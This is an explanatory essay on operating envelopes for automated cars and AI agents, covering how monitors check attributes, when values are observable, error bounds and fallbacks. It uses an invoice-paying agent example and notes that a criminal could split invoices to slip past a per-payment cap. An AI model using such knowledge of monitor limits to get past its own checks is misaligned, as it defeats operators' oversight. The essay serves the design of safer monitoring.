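# Measurable and Observable Attributes in the Operating Envelopes of AI Agents

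## Operating domains for cars and operating envelopes for AI agents

An operational design domain (ODD) is the set of conditions, such as road type, weather, speed and time of day, for which engineers design an automated driving system. Outside those conditions, the system should hand over control or stop. The term comes from the vehicle industry, where buyers and regulators use an ODD to understand what a system is for, and testers use it to limit the conditions they need to test.

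Researchers have begun to propose the same device for AI agents, programs that use a language model to carry out tasks such as answering customers or paying bills. An agent's operating envelope states the conditions and limits within which its operator wants it to act. Writing one is easy, but it is harder to tell, while the agent is working, whether a given condition holds. A sensor can detect rain, but no comparable instrument can detect whether the person who sent an invoice is honest. The value of an operating envelope depends a good deal on how many of its conditions can be detected the way rain can.

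### The design domain of a motorway feature

The usual definition of an ODD comes from J3016, the engineering association SAE International's vocabulary for driving automation. It defines an ODD as the operating conditions in which a driving automation system, or one of its features, is specifically designed to work (SAE International, 2021). These conditions include "environmental, geographical, and time-of-day restrictions" and the "requisite presence or absence of certain traffic or roadway characteristics". Strictly, an ODD belongs to a feature rather than a car, so a car with a motorway feature and a parking feature has two ODDs.

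One example is Drive Pilot, which Mercedes-Benz developed for slow motorway traffic. It is a Level 3 feature on SAE's scale from 0 to 5, so the system does all the driving while it is on, but a person in the driver's seat must take over on request. As Mercedes-Benz (2023) described it, the ODD covered only motorways with separate carriageways, no intersections, and lane markings that a machine could detect. It excluded stretches of road with tunnels, toll booths or traffic lights. It also required medium to dense traffic, fair weather, and a speed no higher than a set maximum. Mercedes-Benz's *DRIVE PILOT*, a page for American customers, gives the speed as under 40 miles an hour and adds daylight, no construction zones, and a driver visible to the cabin camera as conditions.

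Each item in this list is an attribute, a condition that the ODD names. At any moment an attribute has a value, such as a speed of 35 miles an hour, and the ODD sets a limit on that value, such as 40. Some limits are numbers, and others are yes-or-no requirements, such as the presence of lane markings. Attributes can also concern the system itself. In the Drive Pilot manual, Mercedes-Benz lists dirty sensors and a navigation fault among the conditions that keep the feature from starting.

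The ODD describes a design and stays the same whatever happens on the road. The conditions the car actually meets are its operational domain. ASAM, an association of carmakers, suppliers and research institutes that writes standards for development tools, complains that people in the field often confuse the two. When the operational domain no longer matches the ODD, the vehicle has left its ODD, even if nothing has gone wrong. *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems*, the joint ISO and SAE edition of J3016, gives the example of a traffic-jam feature that leaves its ODD because the traffic clears. The feature has to hand back control even though the road has become easier for a human driver.

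The wording of a limit can also leave out how long a car may go without meeting it. SAE International describes a motorway feature whose ODD requires clearly visible lane lines. When the lines fade for a short stretch, the feature keeps driving by using a digital map and following the car ahead. When they later disappear for longer, it asks the person to take over. Missing attributes are harder to fix than missing durations. ASAM concedes that in practice no ODD will name every attribute of the operational domain, so a car can be within every written limit and still meet something its makers never considered.

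### Why a limit needs a monitor

In 2016, a Tesla on Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system, hit a truck in Florida, killing the car's driver. According to Axios' *Tesla's safeguards 'lacking' in self-driving car crash* (2017), the truck had turned across the car's path on a four-lane road that was not limited-access, and the collision-mitigation system was not built to detect crossing traffic. Tesla had warned owners not to use Autopilot on such roads, but BloombergNEF reported that the software still let them use automated steering there at up to 90 miles an hour.

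The limit existed, but it did not prevent use outside it. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents in the United States, therefore asked in *Investigative Outcomes and Recommendations* for, among other things, a built-in safeguard that prevents the system from being used in conditions it was not designed for.

People are poor at watching over automation for long periods, so a limit that relies on a person's vigilance is weaker than it looks. Drivers using Autopilot must supervise it and can see the road, but the NTSB found that drivers in several of the crashes it investigated had stopped paying attention.

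A monitor is the component that compares the attributes' current values with the stated limits. A fallback is what the system does when it detects that it is outside those limits, such as stopping or handing over. In ordinary usage, "fallback" also covers the automatic stop after an ignored takeover request, which SAE International counts separately as a "failure mitigation strategy".

Drive Pilot has a monitor and a fallback for each of its operating conditions, and the monitoring is more elaborate. To keep the car within the permitted routes, Mercedes-Benz stores their boundaries in a high-definition map. The system locates the car by satellite positioning with live corrections and, independently, by comparing the signs, poles and guardrails its sensors detect with their positions on the map. Dedicated sensors monitor the weather, including a wetness sensor in the wheel well. The system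 also tracks how well its own sensors are performing, since a sudden drop in what a camera can detect may indicate fog.

The fallback runs in stages. If a condition fails before the driver switches the feature on, the feature will not start. If a condition fails later, the car asks the driver to take over and keeps driving in the meantime. If nobody responds, the car comes to a controlled stop with its hazard lamps on, places an emergency call and unlocks the doors.

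None of these stages begins unless the monitor has detected the change. In *Defining the operating environment*, guidance from the University of York, Hawkins asks the makers of an automated vehicle to show that it drives safely within its stated conditions, detects when they no longer hold, and then reaches a safe state. The third requirement depends entirely on the second. A car with excellent brakes, for example, will not slow down for ice it cannot detect. Fraunhofer's *Operational Design Domain* likewise states that a fallback can deal safely with an exit from the ODD, provided the system detects that exit reliably.

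### What an AI agent is and what its envelope states

An AI agent has three parts. The model is a language model, which takes in text and produces text but cannot open a mailbox or move money by itself. The tools are functions that perform actions such as searching the mail, opening an attachment, or submitting a payment. The harness is the software around the model that feeds it inputs and carries out its tool calls.

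The harness sends the model the user's instruction and a description of the available tools. The model returns either an answer or a tool call, a short structured text that names a tool and supplies details such as a payee and an amount. The harness runs the call, adds the result to the text so far, and sends everything back to the model. This loop repeats until the model returns a final answer.

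Every action an agent takes passes through the harness, so the harness is the natural place for a monitor that enforces limits on the agent. The monitor's sensors are what passes through the harness and any other systems it can query, such as a supplier database. If a fact about the world leaves no trace in any of these, the monitor cannot detect it, just as a car without a rain sensor cannot detect rain.

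*Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) argues for extending the ODD from cars to AI systems in general, because most audits examine a system's general properties without regard to where it will operate. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) adds that an agent should halt, refuse or escalate when it meets something outside its assessed domain. Usage of these terms still varies. *Ontology-Based Contextual AI Evaluations (OB-CAIE) Methodology* (2026) uses "operational envelope" for the acceptable range of the system's own behaviour and puts assumptions about its surroundings under a separate heading, "operating environment".

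That separation is useful even when a single envelope holds both. Some limits apply to what the agent does, such as a cap on the size of a payment, which the harness can enforce by blocking the call. A cap on a car's speed works the same way. Other limits concern the state of the world, such as whether a sender is honest. Software cannot enforce these limits, but at best can detect that they no longer hold and stop.

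### Measurable, observable and verifiable

People tend to use these three words loosely, but the differences between them determine whether a limit in an envelope can have any effect. The load on a road bridge at a given moment illustrates these differences.

The load is measurable because it has a scale, in tonnes, and a procedure for measuring it. Engineers fix strain gauges to the girders, calibrate them with lorries of known weight and read off the result. Anyone who follows the procedure gets the same value, within a margin that the engineers can state. A scale does not have to be numerical. "On the list" and "not on the list" form a two-value scale, as long as two people who check the same name against the same list get the same answer.

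An attribute is observable when the monitor can learn its value at runtime, in time to act on it. Suppose that a car's ODD allows it to cross only bridges carrying less than 200 tonnes at the time. The limit is exact, but the car's cameras, radar and lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser light) cannot measure the load on a bridge. Even if engineers in a control room can see the figure, the car's monitor has no way to get it, so the load is not observable for this car.

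The last few words of that definition matter because a Level 3 car must keep driving for at least several seconds after it asks the person to take over. A value that arrives only when the car reaches the bridge comes too late.

Suppose the gauges also keep a record. The next morning, an inspector looks up the minute when the car crossed and finds that the load was 230 tonnes. The load is a verifiable attribute, meaning that someone can check it, possibly only after the event. The finding can settle who was at fault and may lead the makers to change the design, but it comes too late to affect that crossing. Verification depends on the record because a load leaves no trace once the traffic has moved on. Without a record, the load would have been measurable at the time but impossible to verify later.

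Whether an attribute is observable depends on the monitor as well as the attribute, so observability can change while the attribute stays the same. If the bridge's owner broadcasts the gauge readings to cars half a kilometre away, the load becomes observable for every car with a receiver. Mercedes-Benz similarly made road wetness observable by adding the sensor in the wheel well. Sometimes nobody can observe an attribute because the equipment is missing, while in other cases no equipment would help, and this difference matters a lot for AI agents.

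### An assistant that pays invoices

Imagine a firm that gives an AI agent access to its mailbox, its document folders and a tool for making bank payments. On Friday an employee instructs it to pay the invoices that arrived that week. The agent searches the mail, opens the attachments, finds the payee, account number and amount on each invoice, and submits the payments. The firm has written an operating envelope for the agent with five attributes.

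| Attribute | Limit | What a monitor would have to learn |
|---|---|---|
| Payment amount | At most 2,000 euros | The sum in the payment call |
| Payee | On the firm's approved list | Whether the payee in the call matches an entry |
| Source of the invoice | Reliable | Where the invoice really comes from, and whether its contents deserve trust |
| Request | Made in good faith | What the person behind the request is trying to achieve |
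| Records | No sensitive ones touched | Whether a document holds sensitive matter |

One of the invoices is for 1,840 euros, from a stationery supplier the firm has used for years. According to the covering email, the supplier has changed banks. The amount is within the limit. If the payee list pairs each name with an account number, the new account fails the check and the payment stops, but if the list holds only names, the payment passes.

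Suppose that it passes. A criminal may have written the email, in which case the source is unreliable even though the email has the supplier's name and logo. Or the email may be genuine, but the employee may have agreed with a friend at the supplier to bill for paper that never arrived, in which case the request is not in good faith. Meanwhile, the agent looks for the invoice's purchase order and opens a folder in which someone has also left a colleague's sick note.

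The fallback is to leave the invoice unpaid and pass it to a named person in accounts. Most invoices can wait a few days, whereas a car cannot stand still on a motorway while someone decides what to do. The monitor's deadline is still strict, because the firm may never recover money sent to a criminal. The monitor must receive the values for the amount, payee, source and request before the harness runs the payment call. It needs the value for the sick note earlier, before the harness passes the document's text to the model.

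## What vehicle standards and regulations ask of an attribute

Some requirements in vehicle standards and regulations apply to the written description of the ODD, for example that it give rainfall in millimetres per hour. Others apply to the vehicle, for example that it detect when the rain becomes too heavy. The industry has no single rule that every attribute in an ODD must be measurable while the vehicle is driving.

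A vehicle may be unable to check a limit even when the limit is described exactly, as with the weight limit on the bridge. A firm that writes an envelope for an AI agent can make the same mistake by stating every limit precisely but giving the harness no way to check any of them.

### What the written description must contain

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) sets out how to describe an ODD in standard 34503, *Road Vehicles* (2023). The standard divides attributes into scenery (such as roads and signs), environmental conditions (such as weather), and dynamic elements (such as traffic). Whoever writes the ODD must provide an "objective measurement" for every attribute, including any they add to ISO's list. They may also introduce new units for the attributes they add.

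Some scales in the standard use words instead of numbers. ISO lists lane markings as clear, blurred, temporary or absent, but does not define when "clear" becomes "blurred", so a carmaker that uses these words has to set the threshold itself.

American engineers classify roads as arterials, collectors or local roads, according to the job each road does in the network. AVSC (2020), an industry consortium on automated vehicle safety, found this classification too subjective and inconsistent to be very useful in an ODD. It recommends naming specific mapped routes or areas instead, so that the car can compare its position with a map and no one has to judge how to classify a road. Naming the area also narrows the range of weather and road-user behaviour that developers must prepare for. AVSC wrote this advice for managed fleets of Level 4 vehicles, which operate only inside a mapped boundary and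 need no person ready to take over.

ISO keeps road classes but requires the writer to define each one the ODD uses. The approved payee list in the invoice example is closer to AVSC's solution. The firm could have limited the agent to "established suppliers", but a list of names avoids disputes about which suppliers are established.

General terms cause a different problem, because they may include more than the writer had in mind. Under ISO's rules, an ODD that includes a general attribute also includes everything beneath it, so one that simply allows rain also allows a cloudburst. If a system can handle only light rain, ISO recommends that the ODD specify less than 2.5 millimetres an hour. Similarly, an envelope that allowed an agent to read "documents" would allow it to read the colleague's sick note.

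ASAM uses the strongest wording. Its concept paper for OpenODD, a machine-readable language for writing ODDs, requires the specification to be "measurable and verifiable" for its attributes. The phrase appears in a list of requirements for the format, next to "searchable" and "exchangeable", so it applies to the file rather than the vehicle. ASAM makes the requirement more concrete with rules for writing attributes. Every quantity must have a unit unless it is a pure ratio, and writers must keep yes-or-no classes, such as whether it is raining, separate from quantities, such as raindrop size.

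ASAM also requires the language to place every situation either inside or outside the ODD, including uncertain or "fuzzy" ones, so that the vehicle has a clear signal for starting its fallback. Each condition becomes a statement that a computer can evaluate as true or false, and the computer then combines the results. Engineers must therefore decide in advance how the system should treat doubtful cases, such as rain that may be too heavy.

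ODD writers also have to decide how to treat conditions that the ODD does not mention. In ASAM's restrictive mode, anything the writer has not explicitly allowed is outside the ODD, while in permissive mode, anything the writer has not explicitly excluded is inside. ASAM recommends considering the restrictive mode for the ODD as a whole. If a restrictive ODD does not mention hail, a hailstorm is outside it, but a car with no means of detecting hail cannot apply that rule.

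ASAM released version 1.0.0 of OpenODD in April 2025. Its project page for that version still lists "measurable and verifiable" among the requirements. The datasheet for the finished standard (ASAM, 2025) does not use the phrase, but it describes a common data model for the ODD and the conditions a vehicle is currently meeting. This model could help a monitor more than the phrase does, since software could directly compare limits and current values that have the same form, though something still has to supply the current values.

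### What the vehicle must be able to do

ISO 34503 excludes monitoring requirements for attributes from its scope, along with basic test procedures, but its clause 7.2 is titled "Monitoring ODD attributes". The clause explains why monitoring is necessary and how a system might respond, but does not specify a sensor, an accuracy or a sampling rate. Its most important requirement is that developers define the attributes so that the driving system can determine whether it is still within them. An attribute that the system cannot get information about would fail this requirement, even if its scale is exact.

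The wording of the clause became weaker before publication. In standards of this kind, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" a recommendation. *Road Vehicles* (2022), ISO's draft for comment, stated that the driving system "shall" perceive its surroundings and be aware of the attributes' values in near real time. In the published text, the system "will" do so, which expresses an expectation rather than a requirement. The instruction to specify light rain by its intensity also changed from "shall" to "should". The published text still requires attributes to be defined so that the system can be aware of them.

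The published clause also requires that either the driving system or a dispatcher (a person who sends out the vehicles) be able to compare current conditions with the ODD. So an attribute could meet this requirement even if only a dispatcher in a control room can see its value, which works if the dispatcher can reach the vehicle in time.

ISO sells the full text of this standard for 159 Swiss francs, and the free preview stops partway through the clause on scenery. The preview gives only the titles of the later clauses on rainfall (10.2.4) and objective boundaries (12.6). The free clauses do explain that ISO asks for an objective boundary and a mechanism for carrying out a fallback because no ODD is exhaustive, a point ASAM also concedes.

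The British specification PAS 1883, *Operational Design Domain (ODD) taxonomy for an automated driving system (ADS)* (Khastgir, 2020), has the same apparent contradiction but resolves it more firmly. It excludes monitoring requirements from its scope, then states that the system "shall monitor itself and the ODD attributes". The most natural reading is that a manufacturer must monitor, but that the document does not cover how to do it well. A note, which is commentary and not a requirement, adds that a safety operator or dispatcher may do the monitoring during trials.

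ISO also expects a monitor to forecast an approaching boundary with "sufficient time buffer", although it doesn't specify the number of seconds. When an exit is imminent, the system should ask the user to take over, bring the vehicle to a minimal risk condition (such as a safe stop), or continue with reduced capability.

Some limits require the monitor to track more than one value. ISO gives the example of a boundary that allows up to two minutes of heavy rain, so the system would need a clock as well as a way to detect rain. In another example, a system may drive at up to 70 kilometres an hour when it is dry but only 40 when it is raining. The car can always measure its own speed, but the monitor cannot determine which speed limit applies unless it can also detect rain. A limit on an observable attribute can therefore be impossible to check if it depends on a condition the monitor cannot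 observe.

The same would happen to the invoice agent if the firm allowed payments of up to 2,000 euros to reliable sources and up to 200 euros to everyone else. The harness could read the exact amount of each payment but could not determine which cap applied.

Because a Level 4 vehicle is responsible for staying within its ODD, AVSC concludes that developers must define the ODD in terms that the system can identify or infer. The system may also get this information from the fleet's operations centre. The test of observability must determine how much weight to give an inferred value compared with a measured one.

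AVSC allows descriptions for the public to use terms that the vehicle does not monitor. An ODD may permit "moderate rain", for example, without the car tracking rainfall in real time. The car's ability to drive depends on how much the rain blocks its sensors, in combination with everything else that affects them. "Moderate rain" is a plain-language proxy for that effect, and it gives passengers a rough idea of when the service will be available.

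AVSC warns that such labels may not be suitable for judging after an accident how a system should have behaved. An investigator might establish that the rain was heavy and the description allowed only moderate rain, even though the car's sensors were working well. The investigator would need to know the limit that the car actually used. AVSC also argues that nobody outside the company can work out a vehicle's complete ODD by testing it, so only the manufacturer can supply that limit.

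Development engineers need the same information before the car is on the road. One of ASAM's intended users for OpenODD is an engineer who needs clear criteria for detecting, at runtime, that the vehicle is unintentionally leaving its ODD. A description such as "suitable for ordinary weather" is too vague for that engineer to program.

Legal requirements supplement the voluntary standards. European Union Regulation 2022/1426, which governs the approval of fully automated vehicles, requires the driving system to recognise the conditions and boundaries of its operational design domain and to respond when a condition no longer holds. In June 2026, the United Nations adopted a global technical regulation and UN Regulation 185 on automated driving.

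### From "light rain" to a sensor reading

Rainfall is one of the easier attributes because meteorologists have long measured it and the unit is standard. Even so, turning "light rain" into something a car can act on takes several decisions, and no single document covers them all.

The first step is to define terms such as "light rain" with numbers. Khastgir suggests that light rain is anything below 2.5 millimetres an hour, moderate rain is up to 7.6, heavy up to 50, violent up to 100, and anything more is a cloudburst. AVSC uses nearly the same figures for light and moderate rain but counts everything above 7.6 as heavy.

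These bands are optional, and other documents use the same words differently. One of ASAM's OpenODD code examples defines heavy rain as at least 5 millimetres an hour with drops more than a millimetre across. A car that follows this example would treat some rain as heavy that Khastgir and AVSC call moderate. Stating the figure in the ODD is safer, as the Capri project did for a trial in London's Queen Elizabeth Olympic Park. It allowed rain of up to 10 millimetres an hour, which falls inside Khastgir's heavy band, so no label would have expressed the limit.

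A rainfall intensity means little without a time interval and an area. Rain can change within seconds and over tens of metres, so every intensity is an average over both. Khastgir requires the writer to state them, such as a one-minute average in a rain gauge or an average over one square of a weather radar image.

Suppose rain falls at 15 millimetres an hour for one minute and at 1 millimetre an hour for the next nine. A gauge collects 0.25 millimetres in the first minute and 0.15 in the rest, or 0.4 millimetres in total. The average over the ten minutes is 2.4 millimetres an hour, which counts as light rain, so the car can keep driving. If the rain is instead averaged over each minute, the first minute counts as heavy rain and the car has left its ODD.

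Averaging over an area has a similar effect because, as Khastgir warns, the rain at the car's exact position may be much heavier than the stated average. The current version of the specification, BSI's *PAS 1883 Operational design domain*, is a guide to implementing the ISO standard and gives detailed examples of how to describe rain and wind in space and time. A payment limit also needs to specify what it covers, because "at most 2,000 euros" could apply to each payment or to each supplier per week. A criminal who knows that it applies to each payment can get more than 2,000 euros by sending two invoices.

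Once the writer has settled the figure, the interval and the area, OpenODD can express the limit as a statement that software can evaluate. The car then needs a sensor reading to evaluate it. Few of these documents help the manufacturer choose the sensor, because ISO and Khastgir exclude monitoring requirements from their scope and AVSC leaves continuous monitoring out of its best practice.

That choice may change what the car is measuring. The wetness sensor in the wheel well of a Mercedes, for example, responds to water on the road, which can remain after the rain has stopped. To use it for a limit on rainfall, engineers would have to establish how its readings relate to millimetres of rain an hour. If wetness is what affects the car, they could also set the limit on wetness directly.

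The monitor also has to allow for the sensor's margin of error. If the limit is 2.5 millimetres an hour and the sensor can read up to 0.5 too low, a monitor that acts only at a reading of 2.5 may let the car drive in rain of 3. To keep to the limit, the monitor has to act at a reading of 2.0. The car will then sometimes hand over control in rain that its ODD allows, which makes it less useful to passengers than the written description suggests.

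A sensor on the car also detects a downpour only when the car is already in it, while ISO expects the system to forecast an exit. A weather radar could warn of rain further away, and Khastgir notes that some vehicles may receive attribute values from sensors elsewhere. But radar averages rainfall over an area and may miss a short, intense shower on one stretch of road, so a manufacturer might well want both radar and a sensor on the car.

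| Step | What someone has to decide | Who sets the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Label | Whether to call the limit "light rain" | AVSC offers labels for public descriptions |
| Intensity | Less than 2.5 mm/h | ISO and Khastgir give this figure, but neither requires it |
| Averaging | Over what period and area | Khastgir requires the writer to state both |
| Software | How to write the limit as a true-or-false test | ASAM, for those who use OpenODD |
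| Reading | Which sensor to use and what error to allow for | The manufacturer |
| Response | How the car reacts, and how early | ISO gives the options, and EU law requires a response |

Khastgir considers snowfall hard to measure directly in a meaningful way, and therefore requires the writer to classify it by how far a person can see. Snow is light if visibility is more than a kilometre and heavy if it is less than half a kilometre. Meteorologists can use this scale, but it describes how snow affects human sight. Khastgir makes the same point about fog and dust. Visibility applies directly only to sensors that use visible light, so it may be a poor guide to what a car's radar can detect.

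For fog, Khastgir recommends an alternative that needs no observer, the meteorological optical range. This is the distance over which air reduces a beam of light from a standard lamp to 5 per cent of its original strength. An instrument can measure it, and it roughly matches what a person would call visibility. Because it describes visible light, a manufacturer whose car relies on radar would have to find out separately how well the radar works in fog.

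## How to tell whether an attribute can be observed

Whether an attribute is observable depends on what reaches the monitor and when, and engineers can examine both before building the monitor.

### Measuring, receiving and inferring

Road authorities own many of the instruments that cars lack. From 2021 to 2023, the Conference of European Directors of Roads funded the TM4CAD (Traffic Management for Connected and Automated Driving) project to study what information traffic control centres and automated cars could usefully exchange. In *Implementation aspects of Distributed ODD attribute Value Awareness*, Vreeswijk, Khastgir and colleagues (2023) point out that a driving system must be aware of the value of every attribute in its ODD. Fitting a sensor for each one may cost too much or be impossible to engineer.

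Their solution, distributed awareness, lets the car get some values from its own sensors and others from outside. A roadside weather station, for example, could send a car the visibility inside a fog bank before the car reaches it. If no source can supply a value, Vreeswijk and colleagues conclude that the car cannot operate safely there and so should not operate.

A car can also infer an attribute's value from other things it detects. *Operational Design Domain Monitoring and Augmentation for Autonomous Driving* (Sun, 2022) uses a Bayesian network, a diagram of variables connected by conditional probabilities. The car compares the lane markings and landmarks it detects with those on its map. The network infers from any mismatches whether the car has left its ODD, using what engineers learned about the system's failures during testing. Sun tried this in a simulated town, where some areas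 counted as outside the ODD, and on real driving data.

Some attributes are easier to supply than others because their location is fixed. Vreeswijk and colleagues sort several dozen attributes by whether their location is fixed, assuming that the car carries a map. The car can look up fixed attributes, such as the strength of a bridge, the width of a lane and places without satellite coverage. It needs a sensor or a message to learn about potholes, roadworks, debris and fog, which can appear anywhere. An attribute with a fixed location can still change in value. Vreeswijk and colleagues also class icy road surfaces as fixed, presumably because the same stretches tend to freeze, but a map cannot show whether those stretches are icy on a given morning.

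They consider visibility much more useful to a car than rainfall in millimetres per hour, and they list it separately for visible light and for the infrared light that lidar uses.

Developers need to trust values from outside sources before their systems can rely on them. For the same project, Kotilainen, Kulmala and colleagues surveyed developers of driving systems and received eight responses, which they report in *Infrastructure Connectivity to Improve Automated Driving Safety and Information Quality*. More than half fully agreed with the researchers' ranking of which values mattered most, but one rated over 90 per cent of the values as low priority. In the survey and a workshop, developers explained that they remain responsible for a crash even if faulty outside data contributed, so they rely mainly on the car's own sensors and treat outside data as a backup.

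That works where the two sources overlap, because the car can check one against the other. Beyond the range of its sensors, the car has only the outside source.

### Comparing current conditions with the allowed set

Once the monitor has the values, it has to compare them with the ODD. *Formalization of Operational Domain and Operational Design Domain for Automated Vehicles* (Shakeri, 2024) expresses this comparison as a short piece of logic. Each attribute has a set of possible values. In a simplified example, the road type can be motorway, regional or rural, and pedestrians can be present or absent. The operational domain is the set of all combinations of these values, six in this example.

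The ODD specification is a list of statements about attributes, joined by "and". Suppose it requires the road type to be motorway and pedestrians to be absent. Only one of the six combinations makes both statements true, so the ODD contains one combination. The monitor takes the combination that holds at the car's present time and place, which Shakeri calls the current operational domain (COD), and evaluates the specification (Spec):

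COD ∈ ODD ⇔ Spec(COD) = true

The car is inside its ODD exactly when every statement in the specification is true of current conditions. If a pedestrian walks onto the motorway, one of those statements becomes false and the car has left its ODD.

The logic works only if every attribute in the specification has a current value. Shakeri gives the example of a car with no smoke detector. His basic assumption is permissive, so a specification that does not mention smoke allows any amount of it. This is reasonable if the car's sensors still work in smoke. But if an engineer adds the statement "no smoke" without adding a detector, the smoke attribute has no current value. If another statement is false, the car is outside its ODD regardless of the smoke. Otherwise, the specification is neither true nor false.

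Like ASAM, Vreeswijk and colleagues want a yes-or-no answer at every instant. They count missing information as "outside", so the new statement would stop the car from ever starting. An engineer who wants a usable car will be tempted to fill the gap with an assumption, such as "there is normally no smoke". This would make the specification look stricter without changing how the car drives.

A wrong value is harder to notice than a missing one. The logic uses the values the sensors report, so a faulty reading produces a definite but wrong answer. Shakeri leaves measurement error for later work, including basic questions such as whether to treat an object on the road as a point or give it a radius.

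### Two situations that look the same

One can test whether an attribute is observable by listing everything the monitor receives up to the moment it must act, then looking for two possible situations that produce exactly the same input but differ in the attribute. If such a pair exists, the attribute is not observable, because no monitor can tell the two situations apart. Better software does not help, and neither does randomizing the monitor's response, since each response would be just as likely in one situation as in the other.

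Let *o(s)* be what the monitor receives in situation *s*, and *a(s)* the value of the attribute. The attribute is fully observable if, for any two situations *s* and *t*, *a(s)* = *a(t)* whenever *o(s)* = *o(t)*. An attribute that is not fully observable to one monitor can be fully observable to another that receives more information.

Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, studied a model that finds the runway in camera images during aircraft landings. Their ODD requires clear daylight with no fog or rain, and the aircraft must be within a cone-shaped region of normal approaches to the runway. The monitor receives the aircraft's position and the angles at which it is tilted and turned, so it can check whether the aircraft is in the cone. The researchers left the weather condition out of the check because their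 data contained nothing about the weather.

They then made altered copies of 2,212 test images by adding fog, blur, noise and changes in brightness at three levels of severity, but kept the recorded position and angles the same. This monitor therefore receives identical numbers for an approach in clear air and the same approach in fog, and it passes both, although the written ODD excludes fog.

A second monitor in the experiment receives the image itself. It calculates four properties, including brightness and the amount of edges, and rejects an image if any of them is extreme compared with the model's training images. Fog tends to blur edges, so this monitor may be able to separate the two approaches. However, it detects unusual images, which are not the same set as images from outside the ODD.

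Dario and colleagues found that only 7,868 of the 12,212 training images, about 64 per cent, were within the approach cone set by the model's operational design domain (ODD). A model trained on the full set would have learned from thousands of approaches that its ODD forbids, and a monitor that looked for unusual images might have accepted them. The researchers removed those images before training. The opposite mismatch is harder to remove, because a permitted approach to an unfamiliar runway may look unlike anything in the training set.

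Dario and colleagues therefore treat the two checks as complementary. They add a third monitor that looks for signs of error in the model's internal values, because even an ordinary image of a permitted approach can lead the model to the wrong answer.

### The smallest possible error

Many attributes fail the test only some of the time. A cold road is often icy and a warm one almost never is, so a thermometer reading is evidence about whether there is ice, but not proof either way. One can calculate how well the best monitor could do with a given input.

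Let *p* be the probability that the attribute is outside its limit, given what the monitor has received. If the monitor reports "outside", it is wrong with probability 1 − *p*. If it reports "inside", it is wrong with probability *p*. The best it can do is choose the likelier answer, which is wrong with probability min(*p*, 1 − *p*). Averaging over everything the monitor might receive gives the least achievable error:

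E[min(*p*, 1 − *p*)]

Suppose a car's monitor receives only a rough air temperature, and the ODD excludes ice. These invented figures describe 1,000 stretches of winter road.

| Temperature | Stretches | With ice | *p* | Fewest possible errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0 °C | 100 | 70 | 0.70 | 30 |
| 0 to 3 °C | 200 | 20 | 0.10 | 20 |
| Above 3 °C | 700 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The best monitor reports ice below freezing and no ice otherwise. It is wrong on 50 stretches, or 5 per cent of the total. Without the thermometer, the best policy would be to report no ice everywhere, which is wrong on all 90 icy stretches, or 9 per cent. No program that relies on the thermometer alone can do better than 5 per cent, so the car needs another input to improve on that, such as the temperature of the road surface. An extra input never raises the lowest achievable error, because a monitor can always ignore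 it.

The formula gives all errors equal weight, but they are rarely equally bad. Suppose that driving onto ice is 20 times as bad as stopping for no reason. The monitor should then report ice whenever 20 × *p* is greater than 1 − *p*, that is, when *p* exceeds about 0.05. With this threshold it also reports ice between 0 and 3 degrees, so needless stops rise from 30 to 210 and missed icy stretches fall from 20 to zero. If a needless stop counts as one unit of harm, total harm falls from 430 to 210, although the monitor makes four times as many errors.

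A low error rate can also be misleading. If only one stretch in 1,000 were icy, a monitor that never reported ice would be right 99.9 per cent of the time but useless. The fair comparison is with the lowest error rate a monitor could achieve with no input. The same problem arises when trying to detect rare harmful requests to an AI agent.

The probabilities also depend on where the car drives. Engineers who estimate *p* from data collected in a Finnish winter can't assume that the same table holds in Sicily, even with an identical thermometer.

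### Where to set the alarm for fog

As with the rain sensor, the alarm has to allow for measurement error, and engineers can calculate how many needless stops this causes. Suppose a car's ODD requires visibility above 150 metres, and a weather station sends the car a figure that serves as a proxy for the visibility at the car. Kotilainen and colleagues recommend that weather information for automated cars be accurate to within 10 per cent. They set this target for a future with many connected cars on the road, and acknowledge that road operators may not meet it today.

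If the true visibility is 150 metres, the station could report anything from 135 to 165. If the true visibility is 145 metres and every error within the range is equally likely, an alarm set at 150 will fail to sound about a third of the time.

To catch every violation, the monitor has to raise the alarm at any reported visibility of 165 metres or less. A true visibility of up to 183 metres can produce such a report. If a road has 100 hours a year with visibility spread evenly between 150 and 183 metres, and the car is on the road for all of them, the alarm will sound needlessly for about 47 of those hours.

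A more accurate instrument reduces needless alarms. With an error of 5 per cent, the alarm can be set at 157.5 metres, and needless alarms stop once visibility exceeds about 166 metres.

This calculation assumes that the figure is current. Vreeswijk and colleagues point out that the interval between updates must be shorter than the time in which the value can change significantly, which they put at about a minute for visibility. Kotilainen and colleagues, working on the same project, allow up to 20 minutes between refreshes for bad weather, which conflicts with the one-minute figure.

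Suppose the fog thickens so that visibility falls by 10 metres every minute. If the report is one minute old, the true visibility must have been above 160 metres when it was measured, so the alarm has to be set at 176 metres. If the report is 20 minutes old, the true visibility must have been above 350 metres, so the alarm has to be set at 385 metres. A car with the 385-metre alarm would often not drive in visibility more than twice what its ODD requires.

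A margin cannot compensate for bad weather that is never reported. Kotilainen and colleagues accept that the system may miss 5 per cent of bad-weather events. They also allow 50 kilometres between measuring points, except in places known for unusual local weather, and a fog bank can easily fit between two points. The car's own sensors have to detect the weather that the system misses, or the designers have to accept the risk.

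Vreeswijk and colleagues also want the ODD to state how long a violation may last, like ISO's two-minute allowance for heavy rain. Otherwise, visibility that fluctuated around the limit could make the car stop repeatedly. The drawback is that the car will sometimes drive briefly in conditions its designers meant to exclude.

### How early the value has to arrive

A correct value that arrives late may leave only bad options. Vreeswijk and colleagues suggest that a fleet operator who learns of fog before a trip could choose another route, delay departure or send a car with a wider ODD. Once the car is on the road, it can still divert or tell its driver how many minutes remain before they must take over. If the fog warning reaches the car a few seconds before the limit of its ODD, the car may only be able to stop.

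Some ways of stopping are better than others. The best is to pull onto the hard shoulder, but traffic or debris may block the way, and some cars can't change lanes by themselves. The car may then have to stop in a live lane with its hazard lights on.

How early a car must detect a condition depends on its speed. Suppose a car is travelling at 100 kilometres an hour when its sensors detect a fog bank 300 metres ahead, and the driver has ten seconds to take over. If the driver does not respond, the car will have covered 278 metres before it starts to brake. Vreeswijk and colleagues say it should brake at less than 0.4 g to avoid being hit from behind. Even at 0.4 g, the car needs another 98 metres to stop, so it will enter the fog first.

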